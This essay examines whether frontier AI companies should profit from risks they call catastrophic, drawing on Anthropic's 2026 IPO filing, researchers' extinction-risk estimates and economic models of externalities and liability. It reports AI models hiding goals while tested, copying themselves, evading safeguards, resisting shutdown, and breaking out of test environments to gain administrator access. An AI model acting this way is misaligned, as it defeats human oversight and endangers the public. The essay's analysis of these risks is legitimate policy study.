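# Whether a company building frontier AI should be allowed to profit from a risk it believes could be catastrophic

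## What is the argument, and what have the companies said?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies do most of the work of building them, and the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The heads of all three have publicly endorsed the claim that AI could cause human extinction, and all three companies earn money from AI. Whether the law should let a company in that position profit is the kind of question that nuclear reactors and new drugs have raised before, but the possible harm here is unusually large. The question became pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest such sale on record, after telling buyers that AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

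### The danger the companies describe

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. An existential risk is a chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. People who work on AI often estimate the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and they call this number their p(doom). It is a personal judgement, because there are no earlier cases to calculate it from. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that inside the laboratories, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

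People might use AI to cause harm, for example by designing a biological weapon. An AI might also escape its makers' control. Developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it to find out how it behaves. "Alignment" is the work of getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend, and checking whether it does gets harder as the model becomes more capable. In an early account of its views on safety, Anthropic explained why by comparing the problem to chess, where a grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's.

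The feared sequence runs roughly as follows. Developers train an AI system that picks up goals at odds with theirs, but it behaves well when it detects that they are testing it. They give it access to computers and let it work with little supervision, and it uses that freedom to copy itself, get round the safeguards and resist being switched off. If AI systems are by then doing the research that produces the next AI systems, humans may fall too far behind to correct anything. Anthropic described this last step in a statement of June 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI quoted in *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*. Anthropic wrote that today's rare alignment failures "could compound as the models build their successors" until it lost control of the models.

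Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Anthropic later disclosed that four of its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, and reached an individual's personal information. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. These incidents fell far short of extinction, but they show that a model under test does not always stay in its test environment.

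### What the companies and their staff have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability and makes no specific commitments. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) fairly points out that the warnings are years older than Anthropic's share sale.

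Amodei has since put his p(doom) between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The upper figure may cover more than extinction, since he told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, called humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". He added, in a passage quoted in City AM's *Anthropic chief*, that with decisive and careful action "the risks can be overcome" and that "our odds are good". The two positions are compatible, because a 25% chance of disaster leaves three-to-one odds of avoiding it. Those odds would be good for most purposes, and most of the disagreement is about whether they are good enough when the risk is this serious.

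Others in the field have given similar estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for early work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has gone as high as 20%. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked about such an outcome caused by loss of control.

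Specialists had discussed such figures for years before they reached the wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a long post on the social platform X. The post, which most reports date to Tuesday 8 September, drew more than 110 million views. Coxon had spent three years on AI research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He thought that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected every rival to be less careful. He said the companies were heading towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also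 quoted his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything".

Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because staff shares there become the employee's own ("vest") only after six. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He kept shares in OpenAI, which could have given him a reason to criticize its main competitor, but he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two (eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* repeats the remarks). He did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety at the time, but he feared what a race would make even a careful company do later. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, also ranked Anthropic above OpenAI in the summer of 2026, with a C+ to OpenAI's C, but gave both a D+ on existential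 safety.

Two of Coxon's former colleagues then backed him publicly while staying in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there on overseeing what models think, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks said the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that Anthropic responded to the alarm by pointing to its safeguards, which it called the "strongest".

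People at OpenAI have said similar things. Paul Christiano, who joined its board and safety committee that same week, wrote that he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if developers build it without better alignment. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself, and said he favoured binding rules to slow everyone down. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including Meta, had signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automation of AI research. Two days after Coxon's post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the companies' lawyers would explain all this to investors.

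Anthropic made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 26 October, after The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had reported wording from a draft. A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, and the filing has to tell buyers what could go wrong. Anthropic used more than 90 of roughly 300 pages for that. In a widely quoted sentence, it reports "concerns", both inside the company and outside, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. The sentence is more guarded than the quotations suggest, because it gives no probability and Anthropic does not quite say that it shares the concerns. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained in *Anthropic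 Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays the danger down "quite a lot".

Other passages are blunter. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The models also write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Anthropic also warns that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safeguards, and that a catastrophe could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

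Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over omissions, so the S-1 is good evidence that Anthropic thinks the risk is worth disclosing but poor evidence that it thinks the risk is 10%. For the size of the risk, we have to rely on what individuals say, and the chief executive's statements are the most informative. The evidence for OpenAI and Google DeepMind is weaker, consisting of a signature from 2023 and, for OpenAI, remarks by senior people.

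### What the companies earn and are worth

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6bn in 2025 and $16.2bn in the first half of 2026, according to Stan's (2026) *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0bn for the third quarter alone. The company priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began on the Nasdaq the next day. The banks that ran the sale then used an option to buy 147 million more shares, bringing the total to $93.5bn. Reports of $81bn leave out these extra shares. Of the total, $91.6bn went to the company and about $2bn to existing shareholders who sold shares. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0bn of shares privately at the same price, according to Anthropic's (2026) closing notice.

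Reports of Anthropic's total value differ. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) bases its figure on the first day's closing price of about $97 a share. *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (Scripps News, 2026) gives a higher figure, and *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the value briefly passed $2tn, when the price touched $114.99. Price movements explain only part of the difference. A value of $1.3tn at $97 implies about 13.4 billion shares, and $2tn at $114.99 implies at least 17.4 billion, so the reporters must be using different share counts, presumably with and without shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. By the end of the week the usual figure was $1.6tn.

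OpenAI is still privately owned and plans to list in 2027. In early November it raised $11bn at a reported valuation of $1.25tn (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its revenue was running at $50bn a year at the end of September, up 77% on the year before. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own, and its earnings go to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

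"Profit" can mean several different things here, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

Mowshowitz's conclusion that Anthropic is profitable looks right for its ordinary business of selling access to models, even though the company reported a loss of $104bn for the first nine months of 2026. Much of that loss was a one-off charge. Mowshowitz traces an $80bn loss in the October filing to notes that convert into shares. As the share price rose, so did the value of what the company owed the noteholders, and accountants record that increase as a loss even though the company paid out no cash. Cash flow was positive by $3.9bn in the first half of the year. In the third quarter, the company had an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or a little under $2bn on revenue of $17.0bn, but the adjusted figure leaves out some costs and so makes the business look more profitable than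 it is.

Investors can make money even if the company doesn't, because their returns come from the share price. The venture-capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed each ended the first week of trading with a stake worth $25bn, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. Anthropic plans no dividends, so a law against paying profits out to shareholders would cost these firms nothing for now. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects ordinary Americans to own the shares too over time, through index funds in their retirement accounts.

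The researchers are the people best placed to judge the danger, but their shares give them a personal stake in the company's growth. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Coxon's case shows what a researcher can lose by leaving early.

A company trying to develop AI quickly puts most of its revenue back into research and computing, so nobody takes that money as personal income. Anthropic has committed between $750bn and $800bn to suppliers of computing power, and OpenAI has reportedly committed more than $665bn. A defender can argue that reinvested revenue is not gain, but it pays for the next, more capable model, which supports the share price and is also what the staff fear.

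### The argument in steps

Direct Message News put the complaint this way: "Investors can buy the upside. Nobody can buy out of the downside." The full argument has five premises.

1. The company believes that its work carries a large chance of disaster.
2. People outside the company would bear most of the loss.
3. Those people have not agreed to bear it.
4. The company keeps the gains.
5. Nobody may gain from endangering others on such terms.

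It follows that the company may not profit from building frontier AI.

The first four premises are factual claims that one can check, at least roughly. The fifth is a moral principle, and the argument works only if that principle is right. Even then, the conclusion doesn't by itself justify a law, because plenty of conduct is wrong without being illegal. Anyone who wants the state to forbid the profit must also argue that it can do so without making matters worse.

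The five premises concern people other than those who buy the company's shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a different concern when she wrote to Amodei in October that Anthropic's risks "demand greater scrutiny" before they become bound up with public capital markets. She was worried about savers, who might lose money on the shares, though buyers at least receive a prospectus and can choose not to buy.

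The claim that a company may not profit from a risk it believes could be catastrophic can lead to three different demands. The first is that nobody should build the technology. The second is that someone may build it, but not for profit. The third and mildest is that companies may build it and profit if they meet certain conditions. A charity that ran the same laboratory, trained the same models and created the same danger would meet the second demand but not the first.

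If the charity is also doing wrong, then the wrong lies in exposing people to the danger, and premise 4, about who keeps the gains, is unnecessary. Senator Bernie Sanders takes this position. He has called for a pause and said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. He talks about "Big Tech oligarchs", but a ban would also apply to a charity.

If the charity may go ahead and the company may not, the profit must make the difference. This is the only demand that requires premise 4, and it needs an explanation of why the same danger is worse when somebody profits from it. One explanation is that money changes conduct, because a company with shareholders will run risks that a charity would not. Another is that profiting from other people's peril is wrong even if it doesn't change how the company behaves.

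If both may go ahead on certain terms, the objection is to the combination, and changing any one part of it might be enough. The company could compensate the people at risk, obtain their consent through a legitimate public decision, or share the proceeds. Anthropic accepts conditions on how a company builds AI, though conditions on what it may keep would be a further step. Its June 2026 policy framework proposed that frontier developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish what they find, and answer to a government agency with the power to act (Anthropic, 2026).

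### Which premise each reply denies

Some critics deny that AI companies believe their own warnings. David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage, and others call the warnings marketing. If the warnings are insincere, premise 1 is false, but the company is misleading the public.

More careful critics accept that the companies are sincere but dispute the word "large". They can point out that the numbers are guesses and that Anthropic's S-1 describes danger only where safeguards are lacking. They can also cite Amodei's promise, on the day the shares began trading, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. But the premise can hold even if the chance is far below Hubinger's 10%. With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, and a chance of one in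 a thousand still means eight million.

The most common reply from inside the companies is that someone else would build the technology anyway. This is also a denial of premise 1, though a less obvious one. People who give this reply accept that AI is dangerous, but they deny that their own company's work adds to the danger, or claim that a careful company at the front reduces it. They judge the company by its marginal risk, the difference it makes to the total. According to Coxon, this is what people at Anthropic actually think.

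The people building AI would die along with everyone else, and some object to Premise 2 on the grounds that this gives them every reason to be careful. But a company with ten thousand employees would account for about one in 800,000 of the deaths. The rest of the loss would fall on people outside the company, which economists call an external cost.

A defender could reply to premise 3 that elected governments know about all this and have let the companies continue, and that hundreds of millions of customers have also agreed to something. Both points are weak as they stand, because a customer cannot consent for his neighbour, and a legislature that has not yet voted on a danger has hardly accepted it for the public. A deliberate decision by a legislature would be a much better answer.

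Premise 4, that the company keeps the gains, is the weakest of the factual premises. Users get a great deal from AI that they do not pay for, and if the technology does "bring cures for major diseases within reach", as Anthropic tells prospective shareholders, most of the benefit will go to people who own no shares. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. So the premise needs rewording. The company and its investors keep a large private gain, and others gain too, though nobody asked those others whether they wanted the benefit if it came with the risk.

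The principle itself, premise 5, cannot forbid every profit from risk, because airlines and drug makers endanger people for money and few people think they should do it for nothing. Its defenders have to explain what makes frontier AI different, whether that is the size of the harm or the fact that the people at risk have no choice. They also face an objection that holds even if all their factual claims are true. Giving up the profit does not make frontier AI safe if building it is too dangerous to permit, and it is not obvious why the builder should go unpaid if building it is safe enough to permit.

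## Is the risk a cost pushed onto other people?

The second premise of the argument was that people outside the company would bear most of the loss if frontier AI went badly wrong. In standard economic theory, people tend to do too much of an activity when they don't pay its full cost, which is a reason to expect AI companies to take too much risk. The same theory covers benefits that a company creates but isn't paid for. People who use the theory against AI companies often leave out these benefits, which matter a great deal.

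### A baker's smoke

Suppose a bakery's smoke does $200,000 of harm a year, spread over a thousand neighbours at $200 each, and a filter would cost the baker $50,000 a year. The filter is worth having, but the baker would pay for it and his neighbours would get the clean air, so he doesn't install it. Even if he lived above the shop and breathed the smoke himself, the filter would save him only $200 a year. The smoke is a negative externality, a cost of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and is not included in its price.

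*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who otherwise favours free markets, also uses a bakery to show how the problem gets harder as the harm spreads. A few neighbours who dislike the noise can make a deal with the baker. A whole city can't negotiate with him over smoke, but its government can measure the smoke and set a limit. If the smoke drifted round the world, governments would have to agree with one another. The danger from AI is especially hard to deal with because it is global, it may be years away, and people disagree about whether it exists.

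Writing as researchers at OpenAI in 2019, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield already expected AI companies to spend too little on preventing harm to people who are not their customers. Their paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, uses the example of Volkswagen's recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Buyers may pay extra for good brakes, but faulty brakes also endanger pedestrians, who have no say in the sale. The paper also warns against taking the idea of a purely profit-driven company too literally, because staff do care about other people, and because treating companies as if they cared only about money can help to make it true.

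With frontier AI, the company emits a probability instead of smoke. Let p be the chance of catastrophe that a company accepts. It can lower p by testing for longer or by releasing weaker models, and both cost money, so up to a point profit rises with p. Write π(p) for the profit and ℓ for what the company's own people would lose in a catastrophe. The company does best by raising p until a little more risk brings in exactly as much profit as it adds to the company's own expected loss:

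π′(p) = ℓ

The prime mark means the change for each unit of extra risk. Now let B(p) be the total benefit to everybody, the company included, and let L be everybody's loss. Society would want the company to stop where

B′(p) = L.

At the point the company picks, its own gain and loss from a little more risk cancel out. What remains is the effect on everyone else:

(B′ − π′) − (L − ℓ)

The first bracket is the extra benefit to outsiders and the second is the extra harm to them. If the harm is larger, the company has gone too far, and if the benefit is larger, it has been too cautious. Neither amount appears in the company's accounts, so one has to estimate them some other way.

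### Putting a price on a 1% risk

Economists value safety by looking at what people pay for small reductions in danger. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The Stanford economist Charles Jones reports in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025) that American agencies use roughly that figure. They call it the value of a statistical life, which doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for that amount.

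Estimates are lower in poorer countries, because people there have less to spend on safety. World income per head is about a sixth of America's, so scaling the American figure of $10 million in proportion gives just over $1.5 million, and an average of $1 million is a cautious assumption. For eight billion people, the total loss would be $8,000 trillion, so a 1% risk of it has an expected cost of $80 trillion.

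That is about two-thirds of the world's annual output and fifty times Anthropic's $1.6tn market value at the end of its first week of trading. A chance of one in 5,000 would make the expected loss equal the company's market value. The company's own loss, ℓ, would be its market value plus the value of its employees' lives. If we assume ten thousand employees at $10 million each, ℓ is $1.7tn, or about 0.02% of L.

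The $8 quadrillion figure leaves out everyone not yet born, so readers who doubt that we owe much to people in the far future can accept it as it stands. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue on this basis that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, and that the ordinary cost-benefit analysis they already apply to other policies is enough to justify it.

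A better objection is that nobody derived these values of life from extinction risks. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) looked at what America has paid to avoid one. By her generous estimate, it spent $3bn on defending against asteroids, which cut its chance of losing its population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. That is $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the benchmark that Jones's approach would suggest. Perhaps people mind extinction less than the sum of the individual deaths. But Chevalier also thinks that the public may struggle to judge tiny probabilities, and that countries may leave the spending to one another. In either case, the low figure would reflect a failure to act on what people want. Cutting the $80 trillion by the same factor of ten still leaves $8 trillion, five times Anthropic's value.

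### The people building it would die too

The people who run an AI company would suffer the full harm of a catastrophe themselves, unlike the owners of most polluting factories, so one objection is that they already have every reason to be careful.

The usual reply to the point that founders share the risk is that they stand to gain far more than they personally stand to lose. A founder who values his own life at $10 million loses $1 million in expectation from a 10% risk of death. If his stake in the company is worth, say, $5 billion, it is 5,000 times that expected loss. He bears only his own share of the risk, and other people bear the rest.

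AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives two examples that don't require anyone to be a billionaire. In one, a developer is about to deploy the largest model so far. He believes that some model will eventually be large enough to threaten humanity, and that there is a 1% chance it is this one. He cares a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as he cares about his career. A 1% risk to humanity therefore matters less to him than losing a tenth of his career. Cancelling the project would set his career back by more than that, so he goes ahead.

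In her other case, a customer can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The customer thinks AI systems like this one are gradually taking power away from people, and she dislikes that. But her own purchase makes almost no difference, so she chooses the AI and saves $9,900. I think most readers will find this case the more worrying of the two, because it doesn't depend on greed or on the structure of the company.

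The founder's arithmetic is flawed, though, because it assumes that the price people put on tiny risks rises in proportion to the risk. Someone who would accept $100 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of death will not usually play Russian roulette for $1.7 million, the proportional price for a one-in-six chance. Each further million is worth less to him, while what he stands to lose stays the same. Jones found that proportional scaling also fails for spending. Using a simple approximation, he calculated that America should spend 40% of its output each year on reducing a 1% risk from AI, but when he solved the same model exactly, the answer fell to 15.8%.

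One can redo the founder's calculation using the formulas for human satisfaction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a paper on AI and growth. If each doubling of a person's spending adds the same satisfaction, an average American should want his spending nearly doubled for life before he accepts a 10% chance of death. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the last, he should want it tripled. These amounts are larger than the straight-line estimate, but a stake worth billions easily covers them.

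The result is different for a founder who is already rich, say one who spends ten times the American average. Under the first formula, he should accept the 10% risk if it multiplies his spending by about two and a half. Under the second, he already has almost all the satisfaction that money can buy, so no fortune should persuade him to accept a risk above 1.4%. The usual reply therefore understates the objection, because a rich and moderately risk-averse founder who believed in a 10% risk, and thought he could prevent it by stopping, would stop for his own sake.

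Founders have not stopped, and Amodei runs Anthropic even though he puts the risk at 10% to 25%. Jones (2025), in slides for a later talk, suggests one explanation: "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" People who start companies are not a random sample, and they may want influence or a place in history as much as money. Another explanation is that they doubt stopping would prevent the danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows that if a rival's system would expose a developer to the same catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the developer's decision about when to deploy, although this result depends on how likely the rival is to deploy.

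Developers may also be wrong about the probability of catastrophe. A founder who thinks the risk is 0.01% when it is 5% would continue even if all the harm fell on him. His mistake is not an externality, and correcting it requires better evidence. Fear for his own life can't correct it, so the objection gives outsiders little comfort in this case.

Developers' concern for their own lives would properly protect everyone else only if their share of the losses matched their share of the gains. If a catastrophe killed everyone, a founder's death would be one of about eight billion, but a founder's share of the gains is far larger than one eight-billionth.

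### What everyone else gains

The baker also sells bread, often for less than his customers would have been willing to pay. Buyers of new technology gain in the same way, but to an extreme degree. Using American data from the second half of the twentieth century, the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create. Nearly all the rest goes to consumers through lower prices and better products.

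If that share holds for frontier AI, a company worth $1.6 trillion to its shareholders creates about $80 trillion of value in total. This happens to equal the expected cost of a 1% risk, so on these numbers the company's work breaks even for society at that level of risk. The benefits are ten times the expected cost if the risk is 0.1%, and a tenth of it if the risk is 10%.

This sum gives only a rough sense of scale. Part of Anthropic's value may reflect a strong market position rather than innovation, and Nordhaus's 2% is an average over ordinary inventions. If other companies would soon supply the same benefits, only a fraction of the $80 trillion is due to Anthropic, and one would have to discount the risk in the same way. One would also have to subtract smaller external costs. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count higher electricity bills near data centres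 and lost jobs as external costs, along with catastrophic risk. But an estimate of tens of trillions of dollars in benefits that the company isn't paid for is not absurd, and a critic who counts possible deaths among other people as an external cost also has to count cures for their diseases as an external benefit.

Gans (2024) notes that economists usually worry that companies develop and adopt new technology too slowly, because inventors collect so little of the value they create. The case for pausing AI rests on the opposite worry, that companies will develop and adopt it too quickly.

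The totals show whether the work is worth doing at all. How much risk to take while doing it depends on the costs and benefits at the margin, and a company can choose wrongly there even when its work is hugely beneficial. Suppose that a year's delay would cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% and cost the company $100bn in profit. If the company keeps 2% of the value it creates, the delay costs society as a whole $5 trillion. The safety gained is worth 0.1% of $8 quadrillion, or $8 trillion, so society should want the company to wait. But the company would give up $100bn to avoid an expected loss to itself of less than $2bn, so it has no financial reason to wait. If the delay cost the company $200bn instead, society would lose $10 trillion, which is more than the safety is worth, and the company would be right to press on.

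### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones asks what someone who cared equally about everybody would choose. In his models, everyone shares in the growth and faces the same risk, so the population cancels out of the calculation and there is no externality. His work is therefore a good test of whether the gamble would be worth taking if the gains were fairly shared.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the American norm, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance of extinction. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing that is equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth, so using AI for another year is worth the risk. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to consumption, and they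 should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

How long people should accept the risk depends on how quickly they tire of extra consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, they should continue for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer but would have run a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the last, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, the yearly loss is 12% from the start, and they should never begin.

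In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the AI, and he calculates the largest risk worth taking. His measure of risk aversion reflects how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. At about 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and at 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, and death rates halved |
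|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does for people with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, because consumption can bring them only so much satisfaction. The last column looks so different because the benefit and the danger both affect how long people live. Someone who expects to live for 200 years instead of 100 if all goes well has a reason to gamble that someone who would only get richer lacks.

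Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is too high a risk for economic growth alone to justify, unless people are much less risk-averse than Jones considers plausible. It falls just within the acceptable limit if AI halves death rates. So a defender of the companies who accepts such estimates has to argue that medical advances from AI would double the human lifespan, which goes well beyond the cures that Anthropic has told its investors are possible.

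Jones acknowledges two limits to his analysis. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many would think it much worse. He also considers only taking the risk or giving up AI, when it may be possible to wait until safety research has reduced the risk. The second limit matters more here, because a cure for cancer that arrives five years late is still worth nearly as much to most of the people who will ever use it.

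In his later paper on spending, Jones assumes that companies will build the AI and estimates how much is worth spending to make it safer. Across a wide range of assumptions, the average was more than 8% of national output a year, giving no weight to future generations. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) set out scenarios in which AI takes over and conclude that there is "an alarming underinvestment" in safety research.

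### How fast should it spread?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, address timing, which Jones leaves out. In their model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

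In their worked example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors that have adopted the technology by then cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%. The best course is to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and speed up adoption as confidence grows. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

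If the technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take nearly 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay now has little effect on it.

Companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model adopt the technology too early because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform can profit from AI-written disinformation that harms democracy, so one of the most harmful uses can be one of the first. This is the standard externality argument, and it assumes only that companies bear less than the full damage.

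The 40- and 60-year figures are much less secure. In the model, society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. If people can learn what a powerful system does only by building it, they learn less by waiting. The damage in the model is also a loss of output, which people survive, and the slow schedule makes sense partly because they can react after the disaster. Nobody can react after extinction, so the case for caution beforehand is stronger than in the model, and years without a disaster are less reassuring.

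Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the same concern with timing to a single AI laboratory, which divides its computing power between customers, better models and safety research. In his scenario, the laboratory has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe if it runs at full speed, a figure he takes from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. He then has it put all its computing power into safety research before it develops anything stronger. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts developing stronger models a year late, it can follow its original path with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and keep much of the rest on safety.

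Under one such plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. This assumes that safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. If research is more productive, a pause of seven and a half months could meet the same limits on risk and delay, and customers would lose about 4%. These figures rest on one group's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. But if the trade-off is even roughly this favourable, a company that goes at full speed is imposing an enormous risk on outsiders to spare its customers a modest wait.

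### Less risk, or no AI?

The externality argument does establish that a company left to itself will take too much risk whenever a little more risk harms outsiders more than it benefits them. That condition is easy to meet when eight billion lives are at stake. In the example of the year's delay, it held even though outsiders received 98% of the value the company created.

A company that pushes risk onto other people doesn't necessarily have to stop its work. The baker's neighbours wanted a filter and would have been sorry to lose the bakery. Someone has to make the company account for the risk, by charging for it or setting limits. If the company could still make money, this argument would allow it to continue. The argument applies equally to a charity that took the same risks, so it gives no special reason to object to profit. It also doesn't settle whether a large enough benefit entitles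 anyone to endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

To justify a ban, a critic must show that the risk is too high and that the company couldn't reduce it enough by being careful. With $80 trillion of benefits and $8 quadrillion at stake, the break-even risk was 1%. On these figures, careful development is worth doing if it could bring the risk well below 1%. If the risk would stay at 10% however long the company tested and waited, the company should stop.

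## Can liability, insurance or tax charge the cost back?

If the problem is that other people carry the risk AI companies create, one answer is to make the companies pay for it and let them keep any remaining profit. Economists call this internalising the cost. A baker who had to pay for the damage his smoke caused would buy a filter without being ordered to, and could still sell bread at a profit. A government could tax an AI company for the risk in advance, or courts could award damages after an accident. The law could also require the company to buy insurance, or to deposit money that it would lose if something went wrong.

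### A tax on expected harm

In principle, the tax is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If the deaths of everyone alive are valued at $8 quadrillion, the tax on each one-in-100,000 chance of that outcome is $80bn. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68bn a year, so a company of that size couldn't afford the tax on even that much risk each year.

A tax at the full rate would sometimes be too high, because outsiders also gain from AI. If a year's delay reduced expected harm by $8 trillion but cost the world $10 trillion in lost benefits, the company would be right not to wait. The tax would make it wait anyway, because waiting would save it $8 trillion in tax.

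Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should reward AI companies for the benefits they create, through grants, tax credits and prizes, and still charge them for all of the danger. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, sees an advantage in making both amounts public. A company that escapes liability by citing its public mission also receives a subsidy, but nobody has calculated its size.

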